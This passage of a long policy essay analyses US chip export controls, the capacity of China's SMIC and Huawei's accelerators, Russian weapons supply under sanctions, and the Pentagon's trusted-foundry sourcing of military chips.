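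The main argument for the controls is that the PLA gets its models from civilian laboratories. McFaul and Bresnick point out that commercial companies, not the state, build China's best models, so a chip shortage that slows those companies should also slow the PLA. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told the South China Morning Post that the 2023 rule would affect military work that is "computing intensive", such as training or deploying frontier models.

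Triolo replies that there is no evidence that any armed force has gained a decisive new capability from generative AI, or that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government. Even if both statements are true, they don't refute the argument, because a PLA unit can use DeepSeek's published models without the company's help. "Decisive" is also a demanding standard. The Pentagon built Claude into its targeting software and had trouble removing it, which suggests that Claude was useful, whether or not it was decisive.

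Hardware controls work slowly and can be bypassed. The Chinese military can still use models that Chinese companies trained on chips they bought before the rules took effect. Chinese developers have also reportedly trained models on the output of American ones, which chip thresholds don't prevent. The controls can therefore keep the military's language models behind American ones, but they cannot prevent it from having language models.

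The export controls probably have a smaller effect on weapons simulation. Older supercomputers can do much of the work, and the TPP formula doesn't treat the 64-bit arithmetic that simulation requires separately from other arithmetic.

In CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen defends export controls that cover all of China. Before 2022, American companies needed a licence to sell AI chips to China only if the buyer was military. Allen writes that the companies complied, but that networks of resellers in China still got the chips to the military. He adds that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages the military to use commercial technology, obscures the military's links with companies.

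How well a country-wide rule works depends on how many chips a military task needs. A laboratory that wants sixteen H100s, as one PLA unit did, can probably find them on the black market. The tens of thousands needed for a training run are harder to hide, though perhaps not impossible. The Associated Press reports that prosecutors charged three people in 2026 with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars. If servers cost $40,000 per accelerator, each billion dollars buys 25,000 accelerators, close to the 29,000 H100s in the training example.

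The H200 licences are hard to reconcile with Allen's reasoning. If nobody can separate civilian from military users, approving 150,000 chips for a company on the Pentagon's list carries the same risk as selling to the PLA's suppliers before 2022. Supporters of the sales accept that risk because they expect bans to speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Huang has said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition makes them stronger, and Song Zhongping, a former PLA instructor, told the South China Morning Post that further bans would push Beijing to spend more on high-end chips.

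China set out to replace imported chips in its 2015 *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the first accelerator rule. The controls could still have increased spending on that goal and given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. This hardly matters for guidance chips, which China can already make. It is central for accelerators, where the net effect of the controls depends on how quickly Chinese production grows compared with the supply they cut off.

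### Whether to extend the controls to mature-node tools

If most Chinese weapons run on 45 and 28 nm chips, only controls on the factories that make such chips could affect the weapons directly. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could try this. Allen estimated that they account for nearly 90 per cent of global sales of chipmaking equipment and that Chinese equipment firms are more than 15 years behind. A ban that covered spare parts and servicing would also gradually affect fabs that already have their tools. Andrei Chang of the military magazine *Kanwa Asian Defence* expects such pressure to hurt the PLA in the long run, because armed forces have to keep replacing chips.

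Export controls seem unlikely to leave the PLA short of mature-node chips, given the quantities involved. Suppose it needed 10 million small chips a year for its weapons. At about 100,000 chips per batch of 25 wafers, that would take 2,500 wafers, or about two days of output from a large fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month. Making the many different chips that weapons need would take considerably longer, but the allies would still have to cripple nearly all of China's mature-node industry before its armed forces ran short, and Beijing could give military orders priority long before then.

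The cost would fall partly on the countries imposing the ban. Triolo cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study that found export controls were expensive for the American firms that make the restricted technology. He also reports that Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China, which suggests that the lead Allen described has shrunk.

Chinese retaliation could harm the US military more than the ban would harm China's. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. Triolo says that all US missile guidance systems contain such magnets, that Beijing is unlikely ever to license them for American military use, and that new sources are years away. China could withhold licences over any dispute, so this risk isn't an argument against every new control. But a control that would delay few Chinese missiles isn't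 worth the risk of delaying American ones.

There is a stronger case for restricting the deep-ultraviolet machines that can print both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. A shortage of these machines would limit how many accelerators China can make for itself, because training requires large numbers of accelerators, which take up more factory capacity than guidance chips do.

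## What happened when China and Russia lost access to advanced chips

China makes its best chips with deep-ultraviolet machines because the Netherlands has never let ASML sell it the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC, Samsung and Intel use. Russia can't make chips nearly as advanced. Both countries therefore offer evidence of how armed forces fare when domestic chipmaking lags, although neither relies on domestic chips alone. Both have kept building missiles and drones since 2022, and Russia builds far more of them than before. The shortage is in large-scale AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

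### How SMIC reaches 7 nm without EUV

A lithography machine can print parallel lines only down to a certain pitch, which is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next:

minimum pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens captures, and k is a factor that engineers can push down to about 0.28. The best deep-ultraviolet machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 80 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and can print lines roughly 30 nm apart.

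SMIC gets below an 80 nm pitch by repeated patterning. The factory prints lines 80 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each one and halving the pitch to 40 nm. Repeating this on the walls can halve the pitch again. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

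Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, examined cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes with its most advanced process, N+3. The finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, which suggests that SMIC halved the spacing of the printed pattern twice, while the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only one halving. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's 6 nm process but about half the 224 million of the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. TechInsights' teardown, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, also found N+3 well short of commercial 5 nm processes, so China's best chips are still middle-node chips.

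They also use a lot of power. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Kirin's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt. They attribute the gap partly to the manufacturing process and partly to Huawei's core design.

### What repeated patterning costs

Each extra round of patterning adds steps that can leave a defect or misalign a layer, and it also takes time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei Ascend accelerator takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

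Defects hurt large chips most. If they fall at random, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent, which implies a D of about 0.0026. The table applies that figure to larger dies, the separate pieces of silicon that make up one processor.

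| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| One of two dies in the Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 | 35% |
| One of two dies in the Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 | 18% |
| Largest die a factory can print in one piece | about 800 | 12% |

Actual yields are probably higher for accelerators, because designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. The 70 per cent figure is also an assumption. In 2023 Hogan reported guesses above and below 50 per cent for SMIC's 7 nm phone chips, against an industry norm of at least 90 per cent. Even so, Huawei's move to smaller dies in 2026 is easy to understand, because at the table's defect rate a wafer of the smaller dies holds about twice as much working silicon.

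### Whether SMIC has enough capacity

In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called the estimate conservative and predicted that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production.

The yield table supports that prediction. About 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer, and at a 35 per cent yield about 50 of them work. If Huawei makes 1.5 million accelerators a year with two such dies each, it needs 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. The older 910C has larger dies, which would raise the total, but probably not above 10,000 wafers a month.

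*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) nevertheless describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as an immediate limit on China's attempt to replace Nvidia. SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

The two views can both be right if a shortage of wafers limits Huawei's smaller rivals more than Huawei itself. One rival, Cambricon, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware noted that SMIC would have to balance Cambricon's order against those of Huawei and other important customers. More factories may soon be able to make these chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong.

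### Huawei's accelerators against Nvidia's

Estimates of Huawei's AI accelerator output in 2026 differ by nearly a factor of two. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for 800,000 accelerators with two dies each. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million accelerators, up from 800,000 in 2025. The market researcher IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's blog citing Reuters. Doubling that gives 1.1 million for the year, so Epoch AI's estimate would require much faster shipments in the second half.

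The next table compares the two versions of Huawei's 2026 chip with two of Nvidia's.

| Chip | Node | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 7 nm class | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 7 nm class | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 1,979 | 3,350 |
| B200 (2024) | 4 nm | 4,500 | 8,000 |

The 950DT does arithmetic half as fast as an H100 but reads memory slightly faster, so it should be good at generating text. Its total processing performance is about 8,000, well above the American licensing threshold. So China can now make a chip that the original controls would have kept out, though about four years after Nvidia shipped a better one.

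Nvidia is also improving faster. In November 2025 McGuire estimated that the best Chinese AI chip had 20 per cent of the speed of the best American one, and he expected this to fall to 4 per cent by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is about 6 per cent in 2027. McGuire was urging Congress to tighten the controls, but both forecasts are based largely on Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans.

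Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to equal 23 million. A year of Huawei's production would fill little more than one data centre like the one Amazon runs for Anthropic. Comparing only Huawei with Nvidia understates China's position. IDC found that Chinese designers of accelerators other than GPUs, including Huawei, shipped about a million units in six months. If all these accelerators are as fast as Huawei's, the Chinese total is about 7 per cent of Nvidia's output.

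### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

Memory limits Huawei more than logic does. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because one bad die or bond can ruin a whole stack. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks from abroad before the United States restricted the sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese HBM factories supply little of the memory for this year's Huawei accelerators.

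| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The figures for smuggled memory are very uncertain because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in distributors' sales. The 240,000 figure may also be too high. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM in its products.

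Huawei's behaviour is consistent with a severe shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September it moved up its next accelerator, the 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December the company asked prospective buyers to bring their own HBM. Buyers who can't find any would gain little from the new chip.

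More memory alone would not close the gap. Epoch AI compares the computing power that Nvidia ships with what Huawei could ship using only Chinese HBM:

output gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte

For 2026 this gives 73 × 2.7, or nearly 200. By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much usable HBM, but its chips would do 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so its lead would still be about 100-fold. Its 2028 lead in memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, would be about 32-fold.

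### How far larger clusters help

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 GPUs in one rack. CloudMatrix does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the Blackwell version of Nvidia's system but uses nearly four times the power. A government with plenty of electricity may accept the higher power use.

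The newer SuperPoD connects 8,192 chips, with the computing power of about 4,100 H100s. At that size, Huawei could not give every pair of chips a full-speed link. Data move quickly within a rack of 64 chips, but data going to the far end of the system pass through shared links that may be congested. Models like DeepSeek's V3, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, suit such a machine because it can spread the parameters over many chips and send short messages between them. The shared links would slow training more for a model that constantly moves large blocks of data.

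The training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 58,000 950DTs, or seven SuperPoDs, for 100 days, if the chip does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed and reaches 40 per cent utilisation. That is about a quarter of the year's 950DTs with Chinese memory. Beijing could presumably reserve that many for a military project, but that would take them from the companies that build China's best models. A run the size of Grok 4's would need about 290,000, nearly all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, including those with smuggled memory.

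Even this is optimistic, because companies also have to adapt their software to Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Zhipu has trained a model on Chinese chips, so the problem may ease as more companies adapt their software.

### China's mature-node factories

Conventional weapons mostly use older chips, and China has plenty of factories that make them. McGuire cited estimates that China made 34 per cent of the world's chips at 28 nm and larger in 2023 and would make 47 per cent by 2027, while the United States made 4 per cent. SMIC's revenue reached a record 3.19 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). That is a fifteenth of TSMC's revenue, but 91 per cent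 of SMIC's revenue came from Chinese customers, and the company singled out demand for power, memory and controller chips, which weapons also need.

This capacity depends on foreign machines. McGuire estimated that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips. China has prepared for a cut-off by buying 90 of ASML's best deep-ultraviolet machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. But he thought China could not keep them running without ASML's technicians. A 90 nm process would be enough to make the navigation electronics in a rocket like Russia's Tornado-S, but not the middle-node chips that attack drones use to recognise targets.

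For now SMIC can supply those too. At a 70 per cent yield, a wafer produces about 310 working processors the size of a Kirin, which includes circuits for neural networks. Processors for 100,000 drones would therefore take about 320 wafers, or four hours of SMIC's estimated 7 nm capacity for 2026.

The Pentagon's estimate of China's land-based missile force rose from about 3,150 missiles in its 2023 annual report to about 3,500 in its 2024 report. These are rounded intelligence estimates, and exact production numbers aren't known outside the Chinese government, but the estimates show no sign that chip controls have stopped production.

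### Russia's factories and wartime supply

Russia has no equivalent of SMIC. RUSI puts the limit of Russian processor production at 90 nm, and the country's main chip factory, Mikron, makes mostly older types of chips. Before 2022, Russian companies designed better processors, such as the 28 nm Baikal-M and the 16 nm Elbrus-16C, but TSMC manufactured them and stopped after the invasion of Ukraine.

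Russia's weapon production still grew. RUSI estimated that Russia built 56 Kh-101 cruise missiles in 2021 and 420 in 2023. Ukraine's air force counted 810 attack drones and decoys on one night in September 2025, while the large raids of late 2022 used a few dozen. Launch counts don't measure production directly, but Russia could not have sustained attacks on this scale from its pre-war stocks.

Such production needs few imported chips. Ukrainian officials count 45 foreign parts in a Kalibr cruise missile. If a Kh-101 has the same number, building 420 missiles a year takes about 19,000 parts, which would fit in a few boxes. Resellers in third countries can supply that many without attracting much notice, and many of the parts are ordinary commercial goods.

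Sanctions have made these goods more expensive for Russia. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by an average of 87 per cent for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for other buyers. The figure also covers goods like bearings and machinery, so the rise for chips alone may differ. But if the 45 parts in a missile used to cost 20 dollars each, an 87 per cent increase would add less than 800 dollars to a weapon that probably costs more than a million.

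There is little public evidence on delays, but the date markings on chips give some idea of how long supply takes. The Jetson Orin in the S-71 missile reached Russia, went into the weapon and ended up with Ukrainian investigators within 17 months of the earlier of its two reported manufacturing dates. Other deliveries may be slower, but this one shows that Russia doesn't rely entirely on old stock.

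Chinese parts have replaced some Western ones, including cameras and complete gyroscopes. The replacement is often incomplete, since the Chinese gyroscope in the Tornado-S and the Chinese minicomputer in the V2U drone both contained Western chips. Levytska reported that Ukrainian intelligence still believed Russia could not fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own. The agency has a reason to stress this dependence because it wants stricter enforcement, but the parts it has recovered support the claim.

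Russia's AI computing looks much weaker than China's. The fastest Russian machine on the public Top500 list in 2025 was still Yandex's Chervonenkis, from 2021, with about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would need 16 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, though it could repeat DeepSeek V3's training in a little over six months. Russia may have newer machines that it doesn't list.

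The two kinds of supply differ partly in physical scale. Completing the same run in 100 days would take 29,000 H100s, which would fill more than 3,600 servers weighing about 470 tonnes and need over 20 megawatts of electricity. A buyer who diverts that much equipment has to hide its power demand as well as the purchase, or spread it over many sites and lose much of the benefit.

### Stockpiles, smuggling, rented chips and open models

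China's results up to 2025 are weak evidence of what its own factories can do. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies in the 910C, Huawei's best accelerator that year. Most of Huawei's accelerators began to depend on Chinese logic and memory only in 2026, and half of that year's output had to use slower memory as a result. Russia also had stocks of chips. The memory chip in a Kh-101 missile's computer appears to date from 2013, although this may just reflect an old design.

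Smuggling and rented computing hide part of China's shortage. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of the AI computing power available to China. Who owns a chip buyer can be hard to trace even in the United States, where CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found at least two Nvidia customers with Chinese owners.

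Licensed imports have mattered less so far. The US government has approved nearly 900,000 accelerators for Chinese buyers, but Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China. If all the approved chips were H200s and reached China, they would match Huawei's output for 2026. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped to China in the first half of the year, far more than Grunewald's figure, perhaps because IDC included weaker models.

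Smuggling more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei, but not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. In a scenario that Epoch AI itself calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, for more than $40 billion. Its output would then reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Foreign chip supplies mostly explain Russia's missile production. That production is evidence of how well a country can import small chips under sanctions when a large neighbour is willing to sell them, but much weaker evidence of how it would manage with 90 nm factories alone. China is the better test for weapons because it could make nearly all the chips for them at home, although it has not had to replace missiles at wartime rates.

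Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, help Russia as they help the PLA. The Russian bank T-Bank, for example, built its language model on Alibaba's Qwen. But a country that can't train such models depends on foreign developers to keep publishing them. If those developers stopped, its armed forces would still have their existing models, while better-supplied rivals improved theirs.

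## How the Pentagon buys chips and from which factories

American weapons makers face no embargo on processors of any generation. But the Pentagon's security rules have usually led it to order chips of its own design from factories well behind the leading edge. Those rules cover only a small part of the chips it uses. Contractors choose and buy most of the chips in American weapons on the commercial market, and the Pentagon often doesn't know which factory or even which country they came from.

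| Kind of part | Usual nodes | Approximate volume | Who checks the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom part from a trusted foundry | 12 nm and larger | About 2% of the Pentagon's chips | Defense Microelectronics Activity |
| Commercial part bought by a contractor | Any | Nearly all the rest | The contractor and its suppliers |
| Replacement for an obsolete part | 250 nm and larger for most originals | Small batches | The defence agency that orders it |

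### Custom chips from trusted foundries

Someone inside a chip factory could copy a secret design or add a hidden circuit that shuts the chip down on command. To guard against this, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Access Program Office in 2004, which hired IBM to make their chips, according to an earlier National Academies study. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency in California with about 200 staff, now manages the programme.

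DMEA audits and certifies every company that handles the chip, including the designers, the mask maker, the fab and the firm that packages the finished die, according to the trade site I-Connect007. The requirement applies to chips designed, made or adapted for a specific military use, under the rule that Spring (2020) quotes in *A New Paradigm for Defense-Grade Advanced Microelectronics*, a blog post for the defence electronics firm Mercury. It doesn't cover standard catalogue processors.

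The National Academies committee counted roughly 80 accredited facilities in its 2024 report. Only 16 were fabs, and many of those had no competitor for what they made. Accreditation takes a lot of work, and the committee found that military orders are often too small to justify it.

The largest supplier is GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's Pentagon work when it bought the company's fabs in 2015. In 2023 it won a fixed-price contract with a ten-year ordering period, which the Defense Microelectronics Activity values at $3.13 billion. That sum is the maximum, and I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract for Secure Chip Manufacturing* reports an initial award of only $17.3 million. Even if the Pentagon spends the full amount, it will pay an average of about $313 million a year, less than TSMC now takes in each day.

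GlobalFoundries runs its best process, 12 nm, at Fab 8 in Malta, New York. In *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*, Bean calls Fab 8 the most advanced trusted foundry making chips at scale for the military. The company briefed visiting National Defense University students on its role as a supplier of "secure, legacy chips". That description undersells the process, since IBM's NorthPole and Nvidia's V100 are both 12 nm chips. But the Academies committee found in 2024 that the Pentagon's access to the newly accredited 12 nm line had so far been quite limited.

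The committee also reported that trusted suppliers provide only 2 per cent of the Pentagon's chips, citing J. M. Donnelly's April 2021 news article "Pentagon Races to Shore Up Supply Chain Security". Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors* gives the same figure for the same year. The committee doesn't explain how the figure was calculated or whether it is a share of chips or of spending, so it is good evidence that the share is small, but not that it is exactly 2 per cent. It is also easy to confuse with a figure in Chesebrough's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), where a chart shows that governments account for 2 per cent of world demand for chips.

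The rule covers only custom chips, which the committee says are a small minority of the chips in military equipment. The 2 per cent could therefore include most of the chips that are supposed to come from trusted foundries, so the low share doesn't by itself mean that the programme is failing.

### Commercial parts and their origins

A contractor that builds a missile seeker might pick an FPGA from a catalogue and order it from a distributor. The FPGA company may have had the chip made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia. The Pentagon is buying the missile, so it may learn nothing about these steps unless it asks for more information.

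Military chip orders are small by commercial standards. President Biden told workers at a Lockheed Martin factory that each Javelin missile contains more than 200 semiconductors, and Lockheed's joint venture with Raytheon was making about 2,100 Javelins a year when Russia invaded Ukraine. That is about 420,000 parts a year. If they were all small chips of one design, a modern fab could make them in about four batches of wafers. The actual parts vary in design and come from many companies, which makes them hard to trace.

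FPGAs let contractors keep a design secret without a trusted foundry. The foundry makes a blank chip that is the same for every customer, and the contractor loads the secret circuit in the United States. A saboteur at the foundry would not know which chips were going into weapons. He could tamper with all of them, but then many other customers might notice.

The Pentagon has one instruction on sabotage of critical components and another on counterfeits, according to the National Academies. Both are difficult to apply if nobody knows who made the part. *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined purchase data for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It found that the main federal procurement database gives "little visibility" into where goods are made or whether parts suppliers are foreign. The Pentagon estimates that it has more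 than 200,000 suppliers. It has gathered information on major subsystems, but its efforts are uncoordinated and reveal little about most of the companies further down the supply chain.

GAO's findings cover all defence goods, not just chips. A January 2024 Commerce Department survey asked American companies specifically about mature-node chips from Chinese manufacturers, including those in government supply chains, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* concluded that end users also had limited visibility.

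The obvious remedy is for contracts to require suppliers to disclose where their chips are made. Some Pentagon officials told GAO that suppliers have this information readily available, while others expected high costs or refusals. GAO recommended testing such a requirement, and the Pentagon agreed.

### Where the 41 per cent claim comes from

People often repeat that 41 per cent of American weapon systems rely on Chinese chips. The figure comes from *Numbers Matter*, an essay by two executives of Govini, which sells supply-chain software to the Pentagon. The figure was circulating by January 2024, when Tegler (2024) covered Govini's findings in the Forbes article *America's Carriers Rely on Chinese Chips, Our Depleted Munitions Too*.

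Govini describes the number in two ways. The title of its chart gives 41.0 per cent as the share of supply chains for weapons and infrastructure that rely on Chinese semiconductors. The text beside the chart says that more than 40 per cent of the semiconductors that sustain these systems depend on Chinese suppliers. Neither is a share of weapon systems, and the two measures could be very different. If one of a ship's 10,000 chips is Chinese, its supply chain relies on Chinese semiconductors, but only 0.01 per cent of its chips are Chinese.

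A diagram in the essay partly shows how Govini traced the links. It connects Chinese "semiconductor suppliers" to companies that sell to the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), the Pentagon's purchasing and spare-parts agency, and those companies to four weapons, including the B-2 bomber and the Patriot missile. The Chinese suppliers include the solar-panel maker Longi and the Shanghai trading arm of Cummins Filtration, an American filter brand. The companies that sell to the DLA include Microsoft and the air-conditioning manufacturer Carrier.

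A chain like this can show that a company with Chinese suppliers also supplies parts for a bomber, but not that the bomber contains a Chinese chip. Govini doesn't explain alongside the figures how it counted, so the 41 per cent is best read as a rough measure of commercial ties between Chinese electronics firms and the Pentagon's suppliers.

A later Govini report counted only major subcontractors. Breaking Defense's *Nearly one in 10 Tier 1 subcontractors to defense primes are Chinese* (2025) reports that 7.8 to 11.1 per cent of them were Chinese, depending on the type of mission. These figures cover companies of every kind, not only chipmakers, so they cannot be used to confirm or refute the earlier number.

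Chinese chips are probably common in American military equipment, given how many China makes and how few of the Pentagon's suppliers have to report where their chips come from. Govini's essay also charts the number of Chinese semiconductors in individual platforms, including Ford-class aircraft carriers and the F-16 fighter, but again gives no counting method. GAO's findings suggest that the Pentagon doesn't have the data to check those counts.

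### Replacements for chips that nobody makes any more

The armed forces keep many weapons in service for 30 to 40 years or longer. When a chip used in one of these weapons goes out of production, the Pentagon can buy a large final stock or look for leftovers on the open market, where counterfeits are a risk. It can also redesign the circuit board and requalify the weapon, which can cost far more than the chip.

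The Defense Logistics Agency can also use emulation to replace microcircuits from the 1970s to the 1990s. Engineers use old data sheets and surviving samples to work out exactly what the original chip did, including its voltages and signal timing. They then design a chip that behaves the same way and package it with the same pins, so that a technician can solder it into the old board. To keep costs down, they can start from a stock of half-finished wafers and customise only the last wiring layers for each part.

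A newer process can be a drawback for this job. Many chips of that period ran at 5 volts, which would destroy the small transistors of a modern processor. A replacement that switches too quickly can also send electrical noise through a board designed for slower signals.

DMEA also keeps old manufacturing processes in use. In its 2015 budget request, the Department of Defense called the agency its "supplier of last resort". It explained that DMEA buys licences to technologies that companies have abandoned, or for which nobody will bid because the order is too small, and makes the chips in its own fab.

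This fab is rarely busy. The Pentagon's inspector general found that DMEA spent $32.4 million on it between January 2014 and July 2019 and delivered five lots of wafers, or about $6.5 million per lot. The National Academies committee replied that this may be a modest price if it keeps an important weapon working. That price should be compared with the cost of redesigning and retesting the weapon, which the committee doesn't give.

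### The National Academies' case against the trusted foundry model

The committee argues that a leading-edge fab depends on large commercial orders, so one that exists mainly to serve the Pentagon cannot stay at the leading edge. The companies that accept the trusted programme's extra controls are mostly those that have stopped pursuing smaller nodes. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) likewise lists trusted foundries' lack of technical progress among the reasons the US Army has few trusted suppliers to choose from.

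The committee pointed out that the companies with the newest processes were foreign. As long as that remained true, it argued, the Pentagon would have to choose between a chip it fully controlled and one from the newest node. It recommended that the Pentagon accept somewhat more security risk in return for better chips.

The National Academies committee's main example is artificial intelligence. It says that around 2018, when Microsoft began work on the supercomputer behind ChatGPT, security rules would have limited the Pentagon's own AI chips to 90 nm. That figure is doubtful, because *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reported that the trusted GlobalFoundries fab could make chips at 32 nm and larger, three generations ahead of 90 nm. The committee may have meant the most advanced node that was practical for such a project, but it doesn't say so. If density followed the node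 names, a 90 nm version of Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, would have had room for about a tenth as many multipliers as the original, and a 32 nm version for about three-quarters. At 32 nm, the Pentagon could therefore have made a respectable chip for running neural networks in 2018, though not one that could compete with the 12 nm V100 in training them.

A bigger weakness is that building an AI supercomputer did not require designing a chip. Microsoft built its machine with commercial GPUs, and the trusted-foundry rule would not have stopped the Pentagon from buying the same ones. The small scale of the Pentagon's AI projects at the time, which the committee also describes, is a better explanation.

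The committee's other example is a custom chip that the Air Force needed for a billion-dollar project to make GPS resistant to jamming. No commercial product could take its place. Engineers designed the chip quickly, but the project then spent years on the paperwork to justify using an American plant owned by GlobalFoundries or Intel, neither of which was making the world's most advanced chips. The rules delayed a capability that the war in Ukraine has shown to be vital.

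Export rules for military technology add to the problem because they limit who can work on such chips. The committee cited a study that found 40 per cent of highly skilled semiconductor workers in the United States were born abroad. Many of those who are not permanent residents cannot join a restricted project.

### Checking the chip instead of the factory

A senior Pentagon official said in May 2020 that the trusted foundry method had failed for custom chips. The Pentagon wanted to replace it with "quantifiable assurance", in which inspectors rely on evidence about the chip rather than on control of the factory. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* describes the method as collecting and analysing data from each step of design and production. Commercial chip designers already do this to catch defects and protect their designs. If a wafer goes through an extra processing step, or a finished chip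 uses more power than its design predicts, the data should show it.

The method relies mostly on data from the manufacturer. It should work well against defects or a single dishonest employee, but less well against a company or government that controls the whole factory and wants to deceive its customer.

Progress has been slow. In 2017 Merritt reported that the Pentagon might be able to use leading-edge processes from several fabs by 2019. In 2024 the National Academies committee found that the Pentagon was three years behind on a legal requirement to set new security standards, partly because of staffing problems and the pandemic. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) still found gaps between the intent of the policies on trusted chips and the Pentagon's practice.

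The committee also proposed that the Pentagon pay part of the cost of a commercial leading-edge fab in exchange for a guaranteed share of its output. It thought majority ownership would be excessive, since the military would never need more than a small fraction of the fab's output.

### RAMP-C and Secure Enclave

The Pentagon has tested the commercial approach in the RAMP programme, which began in 2020, and its successor, RAMP-C. Under RAMP-C, defence companies used Intel's 18A, a leading-edge process in the same class as TSMC's 2 nm. The National Academies committee reported that Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in 2023, after Nvidia, Qualcomm, IBM and Microsoft. The defence companies used the same design tools as Intel's commercial customers, so the Pentagon did not have to pay to maintain a separate set.

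RAMP-C ended in July 2026. It produced test chips, which engineers use to check that their circuits work on a new process as the design software predicts. A weapon programme still has to design the final part, qualify it and fit it into a system. RAMP-C therefore showed that American defence firms can design for a leading-edge process in the United States, but it didn't supply parts for weapons in the field.

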